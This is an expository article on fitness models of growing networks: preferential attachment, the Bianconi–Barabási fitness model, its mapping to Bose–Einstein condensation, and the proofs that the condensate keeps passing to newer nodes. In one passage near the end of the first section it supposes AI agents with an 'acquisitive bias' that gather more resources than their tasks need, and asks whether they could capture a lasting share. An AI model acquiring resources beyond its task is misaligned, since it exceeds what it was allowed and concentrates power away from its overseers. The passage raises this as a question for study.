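# Fitness models of network growth and condensation from small intrinsic advantages

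## Growing networks, rich-get-richer attachment and node fitness

In a fitness model of network growth, new members keep joining the network, and each has a fixed fitness that multiplies the rate at which it gains connections. Physicists published the best-known version in 2001 to explain how a web page or a scientific paper can arrive late and still overtake older ones. For some distributions of fitness, their equations even allow the fittest members to hold a fixed share of all connections however large the network grows.

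A network consists of nodes connected by links. On the web, the nodes are pages and the links are hyperlinks. In a network of film actors, a link joins two people who appeared in the same film. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Its share is its degree divided by the number of links in the whole network, so a node with a share of 1 is at one end of every link. A node can gain links and still lose share. If a page goes from 1,000 links to 2,000 while its network goes from 10,000 links to 100,000, its share drops from 10% to 2%.

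### The Barabási–Albert model

Degrees in real networks are very uneven. In 1999 the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, looked at 212,250 film actors, 325,729 web pages and the 4,941 generators, transformers and substations of the power grid in the western United States. In each case the proportion of nodes with k links fell off roughly as a power of k, about k^(−2.3) for the actors and k^(−2.1) for the web. If links fell at random among a fixed set of nodes, the proportion would drop exponentially and nodes with very many links would be practically absent. Barabási and Albert proposed a growth rule that produces them:

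1. Start with a few nodes.
2. At each step add one node, which brings m links with it.
3. Attach each of those links to an existing node, with probability equal to that node's degree divided by the sum of all degrees.

Barabási and Albert's model combines growth with preferential attachment, or "rich get richer", in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. They also tested the model with each ingredient removed. Without preferential attachment, new nodes linked to all existing nodes with equal probability, and no highly connected nodes formed. Without growth, the number of nodes stayed fixed while links accumulated. A power law appeared early on but did not last, because eventually every pair of nodes had a link.

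How fast a node grows takes one line of algebra. After t steps the network has about mt links, and since each link has two ends, the degrees add up to 2mt. A node with k links therefore gains, on average, m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links per step. The solution is

k = m (t/t₀)^(1/2),

where t₀ is the step at which the node arrived. This is a mean-field approximation, a calculation that replaces random quantities by their averages.

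When each new node adds one link (m = 1), the first node has about 10 links at step 100, 100 at step 10,000 and 1,000 at step one million. A node that arrives at step 100 always has a tenth as many. But the first node's share of all links falls as t^(−1/2), from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over the same period, which is why Bianconi and Barabási wrote in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* that the oldest and richest node "is not an absolute winner".

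The idea predates its name. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces it to the growth processes of Yule and Simon and to Price's "cumulative advantage". The lecture notes *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) credit Szymanski and Mahmoud with earlier work on the m = 1 version, in which the network is a tree (no closed loops).

The rich-get-richer rule can arise without knowledge of every degree in the network. Vazquez (2026) points out in *Local network growth* that picking a node at random and then stepping to one of its neighbours favours nodes of high degree, since they are neighbours of many others. An exercise in *A random walk among random graphs* gives a version for trees in which the probability of attachment is almost exactly proportional to degree. Each new node attaches with probability 1/2 to a randomly chosen existing node, and otherwise to the older node that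 the chosen node joined when it arrived. If c later nodes have joined a given node, it can be selected in c + 1 equally likely ways, and its degree is also c + 1. Only the first node deviates slightly from this rule.

The square-root formula gives the oldest node the highest degree only on average. Móri proved that in the tree each node's degree, divided by the square root of the number of nodes, converges to a random limit. No two nodes have the same limit, and the limits approach zero for later arrivals. The order of the highest-degree nodes therefore eventually stops changing, and the top node is one of the earliest, though not necessarily the first. In a run of about 16,000 nodes plotted in the lecture notes, the third node ended with the highest degree.

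Luck strongly affects a node's final degree. The tree's two founding nodes start out equal, and the ratio of their final degrees behaves like the ratio of two independent exponential random variables. So in two runs out of three, one founder ends up with more than twice as many links as the other.

### The Pólya urn, with and without new colours

The Pólya urn, an older random process, shows why a node can keep its lead while its share falls. The urn starts with some blue and some red balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If x of the n balls are blue, the expected number of blue balls after the next draw is x(1 + 1/n). The urn then holds n + 1 balls, so the expected blue share is still x/n. Early draws move the share much more than later ones, and it eventually settles at a random value. *Basic models and questions in statistical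 network analysis* (2016) includes a proof that this value follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of blue and red balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

An urn can generate the Barabási–Albert tree if each ball represents one end of a link and each node has its own colour. Drawing a ball picks the node that receives the new link. That node gains a ball, and the new node gets one in a colour the urn has never held. Singh, Alajaji and Gharesifard (2023) built this urn in *Generating Preferential Attachment Graphs via a Pólya Urn with Expanding Colors* and noted that, with one reinforcing ball per draw, it matches the Barabási–Albert model apart from the starting position. If the urn begins with a single ball of colour A and the first four draws are A, A, B, B, it ends up with three balls of A, three of B,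 and one each of C, D and E.

The extra ball makes a node's expected share shrink over time. If a node has x balls among n, its expected count after the draw is still x(1 + 1/n), but the urn now holds n + 2 balls, so each step multiplies the expected share by (n + 1)/(n + 2). Together, these small losses produce the t^(−1/2) decline. Preferential attachment alone would preserve the expected share, but it falls because new nodes keep arriving, each with a link end of its own.

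A whole branch of the tree keeps a lasting share of the link ends, even though its founder's share goes to zero. Removing the first link splits the tree into two branches, each containing one founder. Whenever a new node joins a branch, both ends of its link belong to that branch, which is like adding two balls of that branch's colour to an urn. The branches therefore follow a classical urn model, and each one's share settles at a random value. The beta distribution for this case favours lopsided outcomes, and in about 41% of runs one branch ends up with more than nine tenths of all link ends.

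The leader of a growing network is the node with the most links at a given time. A node has a lasting share if its share of links does not fall to zero as the network grows without limit. In the Barabási–Albert tree, one node eventually leads permanently but has no lasting share. The literature uses "persistent hub" both for permanent leaders and for nodes with a lasting share. Iyer (2026), in *A counter-example to persistence in generalised preferential attachment trees*, uses it for a node that has the highest degree at all but finitely many steps, whatever its share. Freeman and Jordan (2018), in *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness*, also define a stricter kind, a fixed node whose share stays above zero forever. Only the stricter kind implies that links stay concentrated on one node.

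Freeman and Jordan also distinguish two weaker forms of lasting concentration. In the first, the largest node at any time holds a substantial share, but fitter nodes keep replacing older ones as the largest. In the second, the nodes of nearly maximal fitness together hold a substantial share, while each single node's share shrinks to zero.

### Adding fitness

In the Barabási–Albert model, how many links a node gains depends almost entirely on how early it joins, but in real networks latecomers can overtake older nodes. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* gives the example of Google, which entered web search after AltaVista and Inktomi but was the most linked node on the web by 2000. Facebook, which is younger still, took that place in 2011.

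Bianconi and Barabási (2001), in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, dealt with this by giving each node a fitness, written η, which stands for something like the content of a page or the importance of a paper's findings. A node receives its fitness at random on arrival and keeps it. A new link then goes to node i with probability

ηᵢkᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼkⱼ,

that is, the node's fitness times its degree, divided by the sum of the same product over all nodes. If every fitness is equal, η cancels and the old rule returns. Only ratios matter, since doubling every fitness changes nothing. A convenient measure is therefore the relative advantage, a, a node's fitness divided by that of ordinary nodes; a = 1.05 is a 5% advantage.

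Working through one step by hand shows the effect. Three nodes, A, B and C, form a triangle, and a fourth, D, has a single link to A. The fitness values are invented.

| Node | Degree | Fitness | Fitness × degree | Chance of the next link | Chance if fitness were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 24% | 37.5% |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20% | 25% |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 36% | 25% |
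| D | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 12.5% |

The products add up to 5.0, and each node's chance of getting the next link is its product divided by that total. C has the highest chance, even though A has the most links. D has the same chance as B, despite having half as many links. Suppose a fifth node, E, arrives with fitness 0.6 and links to C. C's product rises to 2.7, E adds 0.6, and the total becomes 6.5. C's chance is then 2.7/6.5, or about 42%, while A's falls to 18%.

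Over many steps these differences compound. Bianconi and Barabási assumed that the sum in the denominator grows steadily, as Cmt, where the normaliser C is a constant that depends on the whole distribution of fitness. A node then gains ηk/(Ct) links per step on average, and its degree is

k = m (t/t₀)^(η/C).

So each node's degree grows as a power of time, and fitter nodes have higher exponents. When every node has fitness 1, C is 2 and degrees again grow as the square root of time. When fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1.255, and nodes of fitness 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 have exponents of 0.24, 0.48 and 0.72. Simulations averaged over 20 runs agreed closely with these exponents. The formula requires an upper limit on fitness. When Bianconi and Barabási tried an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, degrees grew as powers of the logarithm of time instead.

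A fitter node can now overtake one that arrived earlier. By the formula, a node of fitness 0.9 that arrives at step 100 catches up with a first node of fitness 0.6 at about step one million. If its advantage were 5% instead of 50%, it would need 10^42 steps, so in any network that could exist, the earlier node would stay ahead on average. Single runs scatter widely around these averages. In the preprint of their paper, Bianconi and Barabási remarked that without fitness, two nodes that arrive together keep approximately the same number of links "apart from some statistical fluctuations". Those fluctuations can easily hide a slight difference in fitness, since one founder of the tree often ends up with double the links of the other.

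A node can overtake others and still lose share of the network's links. When fitness is evenly spread, even the number of links held by a node of the maximum fitness, 1, grows only as t^0.80, so its share falls towards zero as t^(−0.20). When the network grows a hundredfold, such a node keeps about 39% of its former share, against 10% for a node in the equal-fitness model.

In a network where almost every other node has fitness 1, a node with a 5% advantage grows as t^0.525 instead of t^0.5. After the network has grown a millionfold, that node has about 41% more links than an ordinary node of the same age, but its share of all links has fallen nearly as fast as the ordinary node's. Whether a slight advantage can ever lead to a lasting share depends on what the other nodes are like, how the network grows, and whether the advantage multiplies a node's existing links, as fitness does, or merely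 adds to them. The same question applies to AI agents, programs that pursue tasks on their own and can form links by trading with one another or delegating work. If an agent has a slight acquisitive bias, a tendency to gather more resources than its task needs, would that bias act like a fitness a little above 1, and if so, could it leave the agent with a fixed share of all the resources?

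## The approximate solution and the analogy with a Bose gas

In the growth law k = m(t/t₀)^(η/C), the normaliser C sets how fast a node of a given fitness η gains links. If C is well above the highest fitness, even the fittest nodes grow more slowly than the network, and their share of the links falls. Bianconi and Barabási found C by assuming that it existed, working out how each node would then grow, and requiring the total to match the number of links available. For some fitness distributions no value of C meets this requirement, and in those cases they predicted condensation.

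### Solving for the normaliser

The growth law rests on the assumption that the sum Σⱼ ηⱼkⱼ, which ties the growth of each node to that of all the others, increases as Cmt in a large network. The degrees alone add up to 2mt, so the assumption amounts to saying that the average fitness found at the end of a link settles down, at C/2. Each node's degree then grows at the rate

dk/dt = ηk/(Ct).

Whenever t rises by 1%, k rises by η/C per cent, which is what the growth law states.

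To find C, consider all the nodes that share one fitness η. The older ones have more links than the younger ones. Averaged over all arrival times, their degree in a large network is

m / (1 − η/C) = m + m × η/(C − η),

provided that η is less than C. The m on its own counts the links that a node brought with it, and the other term counts the links it received from later nodes. So for every link it brings, a node of fitness η receives η/(C − η) links on average. Every link that one node brings is a link that another node receives, so over the whole fitness distribution the two must balance:

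average of η/(C − η) = 1.

Bianconi and Barabási derived this condition, which determines C, by substituting the growth law back into the sum Σⱼ ηⱼkⱼ. They remarked that counting the links gives the same equation.

For equal fitness, the condition becomes 1/(C − 1) = 1, which gives C = 2. For fitness spread evenly between 0 and 1, it becomes C ln(C/(C − 1)) − 1 = 1, which gives C ≈ 1.255. In the second case, nodes of fitness 0.3 receive 0.31 links for each link they bring, nodes of fitness 0.6 receive 0.92, and nodes close to the maximum receive 3.9. The condition does not contain m, so C is the same whether new nodes bring one link or ten.

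C has to lie between h, the largest possible fitness, and 2h. Even if every link end belonged to a node of fitness h, the sum would only be 2mth, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit holds because a node with fitness above C would have an exponent above 1 and would eventually have more links than the entire network.

### Links that the growth law cannot place

As C increases from h, η/(C − η) decreases for every node, so its average falls steadily towards zero. If the average is above 1 at C = h, it equals 1 at exactly one larger value of C, which is the solution. If the average is below 1 at C = h, it never reaches 1 and the condition has no solution. Viakhirev (2026), in *Structural properties of the implicit function defined by an integral self-consistency equation*, proved this for a class of smooth fitness distributions with an upper cut-off.

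The average of η/(h − η) is in effect a capacity. It is the largest number of links that nodes can absorb, per link brought, if they all follow the growth law. When the capacity is 0.5, nodes growing in this way take up only half of the links that newcomers bring, and C cannot fall any further to make them grow faster. The other links must still end somewhere. Bianconi and Barabási therefore added a term n₀ to the count of link ends:

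2mt = mt + mt × (average of η/(h − η)) + n₀.

On the left is the total number of link ends after t steps. On the right are the ends that belong to the nodes that brought the links, the ends that the growth law can place, and the remainder. Solving for the remainder gives

n₀/(mt) = 1 − (average of η/(h − η)),

which is a fixed fraction of all links, however large the network.

Godrèche and Luck (2010) revisited this calculation in *On leaders and condensates in a growing network*. They supposed that the remainder belongs to nodes with fitness close to the maximum, h. Both the number of link ends and the sum of fitness times degree then come out right, as long as C equals h. The calculation thus gives the size of the remainder and consistently places it at fitness values close to h. But Godrèche and Luck stressed that it doesn't predict how many nodes share the captured links or how many links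 each one has.

### Why the fittest nodes must be rare

Bianconi and Barabási gave a family of distributions in which all of this takes a few lines. Fitness lies between 0 and 1, with density

ρ(η) = (λ + 1)(1 − η)^λ.

At λ = 0 this is the uniform distribution. A larger λ makes high fitness scarcer, since the fraction of nodes with a fitness above x is (1 − x)^(λ+1). The maximum h is 1, and one factor of 1 − η cancels when calculating the capacity:

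average of η/(1 − η) = (λ + 1) ∫₀¹ η(1 − η)^(λ−1) dη = 1/λ.

When λ is above 1, the capacity is therefore below 1 and links condense. The fraction of new links captured is then 1 − 1/λ.

| λ | Nodes with fitness above 0.9 | Capacity, 1/λ | C | New links captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 10% | infinite | 1.255 | none |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 2 | 1.094 | none |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
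| 4 | 0.001% | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |

At λ = 2 the condensate receives half of all new links. That is a quarter of all link ends, because one end of every link belongs to the node that added it. A condensate that received every new link would have half of the link ends.

The table shows that links concentrate when very fit nodes are rare, because when such nodes are common they compete with each other for links. If C equals 1, a node of fitness 0.9 can absorb 9 links for each link it brings, and a node of fitness 0.99 can absorb 99. The uniform distribution has many nodes this fit. Those with fitness between 0.9 and 0.99 contribute about 2.2 to the capacity, and those between 0.99 and 0.999 another 2.3. Each further tenfold reduction in the distance to 1 adds about as much again, so the total has no limit and the nodes would absorb far more links than exist. C therefore has to rise to 1.255 to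 match the links available, and at that value each of these nodes grows more slowly than the network.

At λ = 2, by contrast, all the nodes with fitness above 0.9 add only 0.014 to the capacity. The remaining nodes are mostly unfit and absorb little, so half of the links go to whichever nodes are closest to the maximum fitness. A very fit node gains a large share of the links when few others have similar fitness.

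Whether links condense depends on the whole shape of the fitness distribution, not just on how thin it is at the top. At λ = 0.5 the density falls to zero at the maximum, but the middling nodes can still absorb two links for each one brought, so no links condense. *First to Market is not Everything* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) derives the condition for the wider family of beta distributions, whose density is proportional to η^(α−1)(1 − η)^(β−1). Links condense only if β is greater than α + 1. Raising α moves nodes from the bottom of the range towards the middle, so the top must be thinner before any links are left over.

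Links therefore cannot condense in this model if a fixed fraction of nodes, however small, has exactly the maximum fitness, because those nodes would have infinite capacity at C = h. For the same reason, Borgs and colleagues found no condensation when fitness can take only a finite number of values. So a population with just two kinds of node, ordinary ones and slightly fitter ones that keep arriving at a constant rate, is always in the fit-get-richer phase.

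These conditions apply to networks that grow without limit, and whether they hold can depend on details that would be undetectable in a finite network. For example, removing all nodes with a fitness above 0.99 from the distribution with λ = 2 removes only one node in a million. The density at the new maximum fitness is no longer zero, so by Viakhirev's criterion the equation for C has a solution again and, strictly speaking, nothing condenses. Yet a network of 10,000 nodes would very probably have contained none of the removed nodes, so it would grow exactly as before. The new C exceeds the new maximum fitness by only about 10^(−710), so the predicted loss of share would be far too slow to detect. Viakhirev also called the link between the averaged equation and the random model "delicate", because the highest fitness present in an actual network depends on chance.

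### Condensation in a gas

In physics, a leftover that no formula can place was already known to mark Bose–Einstein condensation. A particle confined to a box can occupy only certain states, each with its own energy, and the one with the lowest energy is the ground state. Any number of bosons, a class of particles that includes photons and rubidium-87 atoms, can share a state. Identical bosons are also impossible to tell apart, which changes the odds of finding them together.

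*A primer on quantum fluids* (2016) uses two particles and three equally accessible cells to show that identical bosons are more likely than distinguishable particles to share a cell. Distinguishable particles have nine equally likely arrangements, three of which put both in the same cell, so the chance of sharing is 1/3. Swapping two identical bosons does not produce a new arrangement, so they have only six, and the chance is 1/2. Counting bosons thus has a rich-get-richer element, like a Pólya urn, in which each drawn ball is returned with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball in each of three colours, the second draw matches the first with probability 2/4, the same as for the bosons.

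In a gas of bosons that exert no forces on one another, the average number of particles in a state of energy E is

1 / (e^((E−μ)/T) − 1),

where T is the temperature, expressed in units of energy. The constant μ, the chemical potential, takes whatever value makes the numbers in all the states add up to the number of particles in the box. If the ground state has energy 0, μ cannot be positive, because the formula would then give a negative number of particles.

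If we add particles to the box at a constant temperature, μ at first rises towards 0 and every state fills up a little. But a three-dimensional box has few states of very low energy, so the states above the ground state can together hold only a limited number of particles, even when μ reaches 0. Any further particles go into the ground state. Einstein predicted this in 1925: "A separation occurs; a part condenses, the rest remains a saturated ideal gas."

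Cooling the gas causes condensation, just as adding particles does, because the higher states can hold fewer particles at lower temperatures. At half the temperature at which condensation begins, about 65% of the particles are in the ground state. Cornell and Wieman first produced such a condensate in a gas in 1995 by cooling rubidium atoms to 200 billionths of a degree above absolute zero.

To add up the particles, physicists replace the separate states with a continuous range of energies. This approximation gives the ground state no weight, so the total leaves out the one state that can hold an unlimited number of particles. The surplus particles missing from the total must therefore be in the ground state.

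Even in a gas, this argument is exact only for an ideal case. *Can a Bose gas be saturated?* (Tammuz, Smith and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment that varied the number of potassium atoms at a constant temperature. Condensation began at about 200,000 atoms. As the number rose from there to 450,000, only half of the additional atoms joined the condensate, and the rest went into states that should already have been full. Weak repulsion between the atoms caused this. Tammuz and colleagues repeated the measurements at different strengths of repulsion and extrapolated to zero repulsion, where the results agreed with Einstein's picture.

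### Fitness as energy

Bianconi and Barabási mapped the network onto a gas by giving each node an energy ε, defined by η = e^(−ε/T). The fittest possible node, with fitness 1, has energy 0, and less fit nodes have higher energies.

| Growing network | Bose gas |
|---|---|
| Node | Energy level |
| End of a link | Particle |
| Fitness η | Energy ε, where η = e^(−ε/T) |
| Normaliser C | Chemical potential μ, where C = e^(−μ/T) |
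| Links received per link brought, η/(C − η) | Average number of particles, 1/(e^((ε−μ)/T) − 1) |
| Limit on C (no lower than 1) | Limit on μ (no higher than 0) |

The row for links received follows from the definitions. Dividing the top and bottom of η/(C − η) by η gives 1/(C/η − 1), and C/η is e^((ε−μ)/T). The condition that determines C in the network therefore has exactly the same form as the condition that determines μ in a gas, and it stops having a solution in the same way. *Evolution of networks*, a review of the field, describes the result as a mapping between two sets of equations.

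Bianconi and Barabási pointed out that the processes behind the equations are quite different. Particles in a gas keep jumping between levels, which is how the gas reaches equilibrium, while links in the network stay where they are. A gas also has a fixed set of levels and a fixed number of particles, while each step of the network's growth adds one level and 2m particles. They argued that the distribution of links over fitness nevertheless settles down as the network grows, so the equilibrium formula applies in the long run.

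Temperature has no counterpart in the network. Each node has a fitness, and one can choose any T to convert it into an energy. A different T rescales all the energies but doesn't change how the network grows. Bianconi and Barabási called T a "dummy variable" in the preprint of their paper. T has an effect only if one varies it while keeping the distribution of energies the same, which changes the fitness values. "Cooling" a network in this way makes its nodes less equal in fitness. For example, two nodes with energies 0.1 and 0.2 differ in fitness by a factor of 1.1 at T = 1 and by a factor of 2.7 at T = 0.1.

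Godrèche and Luck used temperature in this way, with energies ε between 0 and 1 and a density of 2ε. At infinite temperature, all nodes are equally fit and the model reduces to the Barabási–Albert model. At zero temperature, the fittest node so far receives every new link. Condensation occurs below T = 0.712. At that temperature, the least fit nodes are about a quarter as fit as the fittest. At T = 0.4, the condensate receives 57% of new links, according to the formula for the remainder.

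Godrèche and Luck compared the requirement that high fitness be rare to the fact that a free Bose gas condenses only in more than two dimensions, where low-energy states are scarce enough. Adding enough particles always makes a three-dimensional gas condense, but adding links to each new node does not have this effect on a network, because the number of links per new node, m, cancels out of the condition for condensation.

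The algebra is not specific to quantum particles. *Quantum mechanical formalism for biological evolution* (2010) applies it to Kingman's model of an asexual population, in which each mutation gives an offspring a new fitness at random. The population's distribution of fitness also follows the Bose formula. If mutations seldom produce nearly maximal fitness, strong selection and a low mutation rate can leave a fixed fraction of individuals with the fittest genotype. The gas, the population and the network each have a supply that exceeds a limited capacity.

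### Three phases and a single winner

Bianconi and Barabási concluded that growing networks have three phases, a term physicists use for distinct regimes such as liquid and vapour.

The scale-free phase is the Barabási–Albert model, with equal fitness for all. The proportion of nodes with k links falls as k^(−3).

In the fit-get-richer phase, fitness varies and the condition for C has a solution. Fitter nodes overtake older ones, but every node's share still shrinks to zero because C is above h. For the uniform distribution, the proportion of nodes with k links falls roughly as k^(−2.26), more slowly than with equal fitness, so very large nodes are more common. The decline in share slows as the distribution approaches the threshold. When the network grows a hundredfold, a node of nearly maximal fitness keeps 39% of its former share at λ = 0 and 67% at λ = 0.5. Close to λ = 1, someone observing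 a network for a limited time could easily mistake this phase for condensation.

In the remaining phase, the condensate, the condition has no solution. Here Bianconi and Barabási went beyond counting link ends and relied on the analogy with a gas, where the surplus sits in the lowest energy level. The lowest level in the network is the fittest node, so they assigned all of n₀ to that node. They predicted "a real winner-takes-all phenomenon", in which the fittest node holds a fixed fraction of links even though new competitors keep arriving. At λ = 2, half of all links in the network would connect to it. In their simulations the largest node kept a constant share, which seemed to support the prediction.

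In the preprint, they suggested Microsoft's continued dominance of the fast-growing market for operating systems as a real example. They were less sure about the web. A crawl of more than 200 million pages had found a page with about 10 million links, but nobody knew whether it would keep its share as the web grew. The published paper leaves this discussion out.

The inference that a single node holds the surplus relies on a loose part of the analogy. A gas has one fixed ground state. In a network whose fitness values come ever closer to h without reaching it, a fitter node always arrives eventually, starting with only its own m links, so the fittest node cannot hold a fixed fraction of the links at every moment. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007), another review, more cautiously describes the winners as the fittest nodes, a vanishingly small fraction of the total. Borgs and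 colleagues confirmed the size of the captured share but found that it keeps passing to ever fitter nodes, and they renamed the condensate the "innovation-pays-off" phase.

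## What has been proved about who holds the captured links

Mathematicians have confirmed the predicted size of the condensate but disproved the prediction that a single node holds it. For the distributions that Bianconi and Barabási used, the captured links spread over a growing number of nodes, and even the largest node's share falls to zero.

### Three strengths of concentration

Freeman and Jordan give exact definitions of the three kinds of lasting concentration. Scale fitness so that its maximum, h, is 1.

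Condensation concerns the group of nodes with fitness between 1 − ε and 1. The average share of link ends that belong to these nodes approaches a limit as the network grows, and condensation occurs if this limit stays above some fixed positive number however small ε is. The network has to grow without limit before ε shrinks, because a finite network has no nodes in a narrow enough band, so the opposite order would always give zero.

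The test for extensive condensation is the same, but it applies to the largest single node in the band, which can change as the network grows.

For a persistent hub, one fixed node has to keep a lasting share.

If there is a persistent hub, the largest node at any time has at least the hub's share. If the largest node in the band has a lasting share, so does the band. A comparison of three growth rules shows that neither implication works in reverse.

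| Rule for placing a new link | Nodes near maximum fitness, together | Largest node at each time | One fixed node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability proportional to fitness times degree, in the condensing phase | lasting share | no lasting share | no lasting share |
| Sample several nodes by degree, link to the fittest | lasting share | lasting share | no lasting share |
| Sample several nodes by degree, link to the one with most links | rule ignores fitness | lasting share | lasting share |

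The entries in the top row hold for the usual families of fitness distributions, and those in the other two rows hold only for samples of more than two nodes. Malyshkin and Paquette proved the result in the bottom row.

The analogy with a Bose gas cannot settle which kind of condensation occurs in a network, because the surplus in a free Bose gas does not always collect in a single state. Van den Berg and co-authors showed that, in an intermediate range of temperatures, the surplus is spread so thinly over many states that none holds a fixed fraction of the particles.

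### The captured share exists

The usual way to analyse a growing network is to follow the expected number of nodes of each degree. This works when the denominator in the attachment rule is known in advance, but in the fitness model that denominator, the sum of fitness times degree, is random. Borgs and colleagues avoided this problem by modelling the network as an urn process.

If fitness can take only a finite number of values, the urn works like the one for the Barabási–Albert tree, except that a ball's colour is the fitness of its node and the chance of drawing a ball is proportional to that fitness. The new node's ball also gets a colour at random from the fitness distribution. By an existing theorem on urns with finitely many colours, the proportions of the colours converge. The limits come from a matrix of the average number of balls of each colour that a draw adds, weighted by fitness,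 and the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the normaliser C.

A continuous range of fitness would need infinitely many colours, which the theorem doesn't cover. Borgs and colleagues therefore bounded the network's behaviour using two simpler networks. Their published proof shows the idea for an infinite, increasing list of fitness values. Both simpler networks keep every value up to some cut-off. In one, all fitter nodes get the maximum fitness, so they take more links from the rest than they would in the actual network, while in the other they get fitness 0 and take none. The links held by nodes below the cut-off must lie between these two cases, which converge as the cut-off rises.

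The theorem applies when each new node adds one link and fitness has an upper limit. Fitness may be discrete or have a continuous density that is positive over the whole range. For any range of fitness that stops short of the maximum, the number of link ends per node converges, with probability 1, to the mean-field value. Borgs and colleagues also found that, among nodes of the same fitness η, the proportion with k links falls as k^(−(1 + C/η)). In the condensing phase C is 1, so the exponent is −3 for nodes of fitness 0.5 and close to −2 for the fittest.

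The theorem also shows that the captured links keep passing to newer nodes. Suppose the highest fitness in the network at some moment is f*. As the network grows without limit, nodes with fitness up to f* end up with at most 1 + I link ends for each link in the network, where I is the capacity, the average of η/(1 − η). Every link has two ends, so at least 1 − I ends per link must eventually belong to nodes fitter than f*, all of which arrived after that moment. If the capacity is 0.5, these later nodes eventually hold at least a quarter of all link ends. The same argument applies from any later moment.

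For a continuous fitness distribution, this rules out a persistent hub. Each node has a fitness below the maximum, so we can choose a band of fitness values around it that also stops short of the maximum. The theorem gives the share of links held by all nodes in the band, and narrowing the band makes that share as small as we like. But it does not determine whether some node, not always the same one, holds a large share at each moment. Borgs and colleagues left open how the links are divided among the fittest nodes present, and how fast fitter nodes take over.

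Borgs and colleagues also treated fitness values with no upper limit. C must then be larger than every possible fitness, so no finite value works, and the number of links that a node of any given fitness attracts per link it brought falls to zero. In the limit, nodes of each fitness hold only the link ends they brought themselves, while all the received ends, half of the total, are held by nodes of ever higher fitness. This happens however rare the high values are, and they suggested the name "Innovation-Wins-All" for this phase.

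### Changing the details of attachment

The urn proof depends on the exact attachment rule, although physicists expected such details not to matter. Dereich and Ortgiese (2013), in *Robust analysis of preferential attachment models with fitness*, found a proof that works for a whole class of rules. It requires three things:

- The average number of links that a node gains from a newcomer is proportional to its fitness times one plus the number of links it has already received.
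- The variance of that number is at most a constant multiple of its average.
- Gains by different nodes in the same step are negatively correlated.

Newcomers can bring a fixed number of links or a random number.

The proof closes in on C by improving a rough bound again and again. Take the case of one link per newcomer, where C can't exceed 2. If C is at most θ, each node gains links at least as fast as the growth law would give with θ in place of C. This guarantees a minimum number of link ends to the less fit nodes. The total number of ends is fixed, so it limits what remains for the fittest, and hence the sum of fitness times degree. The new upper bound on C is

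T(θ) = 1 + (θ − 1) × (average of η/(θ − η)).

We can put the new bound in place of θ and repeat. With fitness spread evenly between 0 and 1, the successive bounds are 2, 1.386, 1.298, 1.271, ..., approaching the mean-field value of 1.255. With the density 3(1 − η)², which produces condensation, they are 2, 1.159, 1.057, 1.025, ..., approaching 1. A similar argument from below completes the proof.

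The process stops at a fixed point, a value of θ for which T(θ) = θ. There is always one at θ = 1. There is another above 1 only if the average of η/(θ − η) equals 1 for some θ > 1, which is Bianconi and Barabási's condition for C. Links condense when there is no fixed point above 1.

Condensation is robust to changes in the model, but its threshold depends on whether a newcomer's starting weight matches the number of links it brings. In Bianconi and Barabási's model, a newcomer that brings m links starts with degree m, and m cancels out of the condition for condensation. In Dereich and Ortgiese's version, every newcomer starts with weight 1 however many links it brings, and links condense when the capacity is below m. If the fitness distribution has a capacity of 2, links never condense in the original model, but they do in Dereich and Ortgiese's version when each newcomer brings three links,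 and the condensate then receives one link in three.

Fountoulakis and Iyer (2021), in *Condensation phenomena in preferential attachment trees with neighbourhood influence*, proved that condensation can also occur when a node's attractiveness depends on the fitness of its neighbours as well as its own.

### Why the largest node's share vanishes

Dereich, Mailler and Mörters (2016), in *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes*, answered much of what Borgs and colleagues had left open. They proved that in the standard tree model, the largest node's share of links tends to zero in probability. This means the chance that any node holds more than a fixed share of the links, such as 1%, tends to zero as the network grows.

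The theorem assumes that the fitness distribution has a regularly varying tail, meaning that the proportion of nodes within ε of the maximum fitness shrinks as ε^β, up to factors, such as logarithms, that change more slowly than any power of ε. The beta distributions satisfy this, with the same β as in their formula. So does Bianconi and Barabási's own family, (λ + 1)(1 − η)^λ, with β = λ + 1. Their claim that the fittest node keeps a finite share is therefore false for the distributions they used to illustrate it. Dereich and colleagues called the name "winner-takes-all" heavily misleading, and noted that their theorem also conflicts with Godrèche and Luck's conclusions from simulations.

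The proof replaces numbered steps with continuous time. Each link end has an alarm that goes off at random, at a rate equal to the fitness of its node. Whenever an alarm goes off, a newcomer arrives and links to that node. The next alarm belongs to a given node with probability proportional to its fitness times its degree, so the network grows by the same rule as before, but each node, once it has arrived, grows independently of the others. At time x after its arrival, a node of fitness η has about e^(ηx) links, multiplied by a random factor. From here on, t stands for this continuous time. In the condensing phase the number of nodes grows roughly as e^t, so t is roughly the natural logarithm of the network's size.

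Which node leads at time t? An early node has had a long time to grow, but few nodes existed when it arrived, so it is unlikely to be exceptionally fit. A late node may be the fittest of millions but has had little time. At time s there are about e^s nodes, and the fittest of them falls short of the maximum by about e^(−s/β). By time t its degree is roughly

exp[(t − s)(1 − e^(−s/β))].

With β = 3 and t = 20, the candidates compare as follows.

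| Arrival time s | Nodes present by then | Fitness of the best one | Its degree at t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.49 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.81 | 190,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.96 | 15,000 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 0.993 | 140 |

The best compromise arrives at about s = 5. These figures are accurate enough to rank the candidates but not to calculate the leader's share, because e^t only roughly estimates the size of the whole network.

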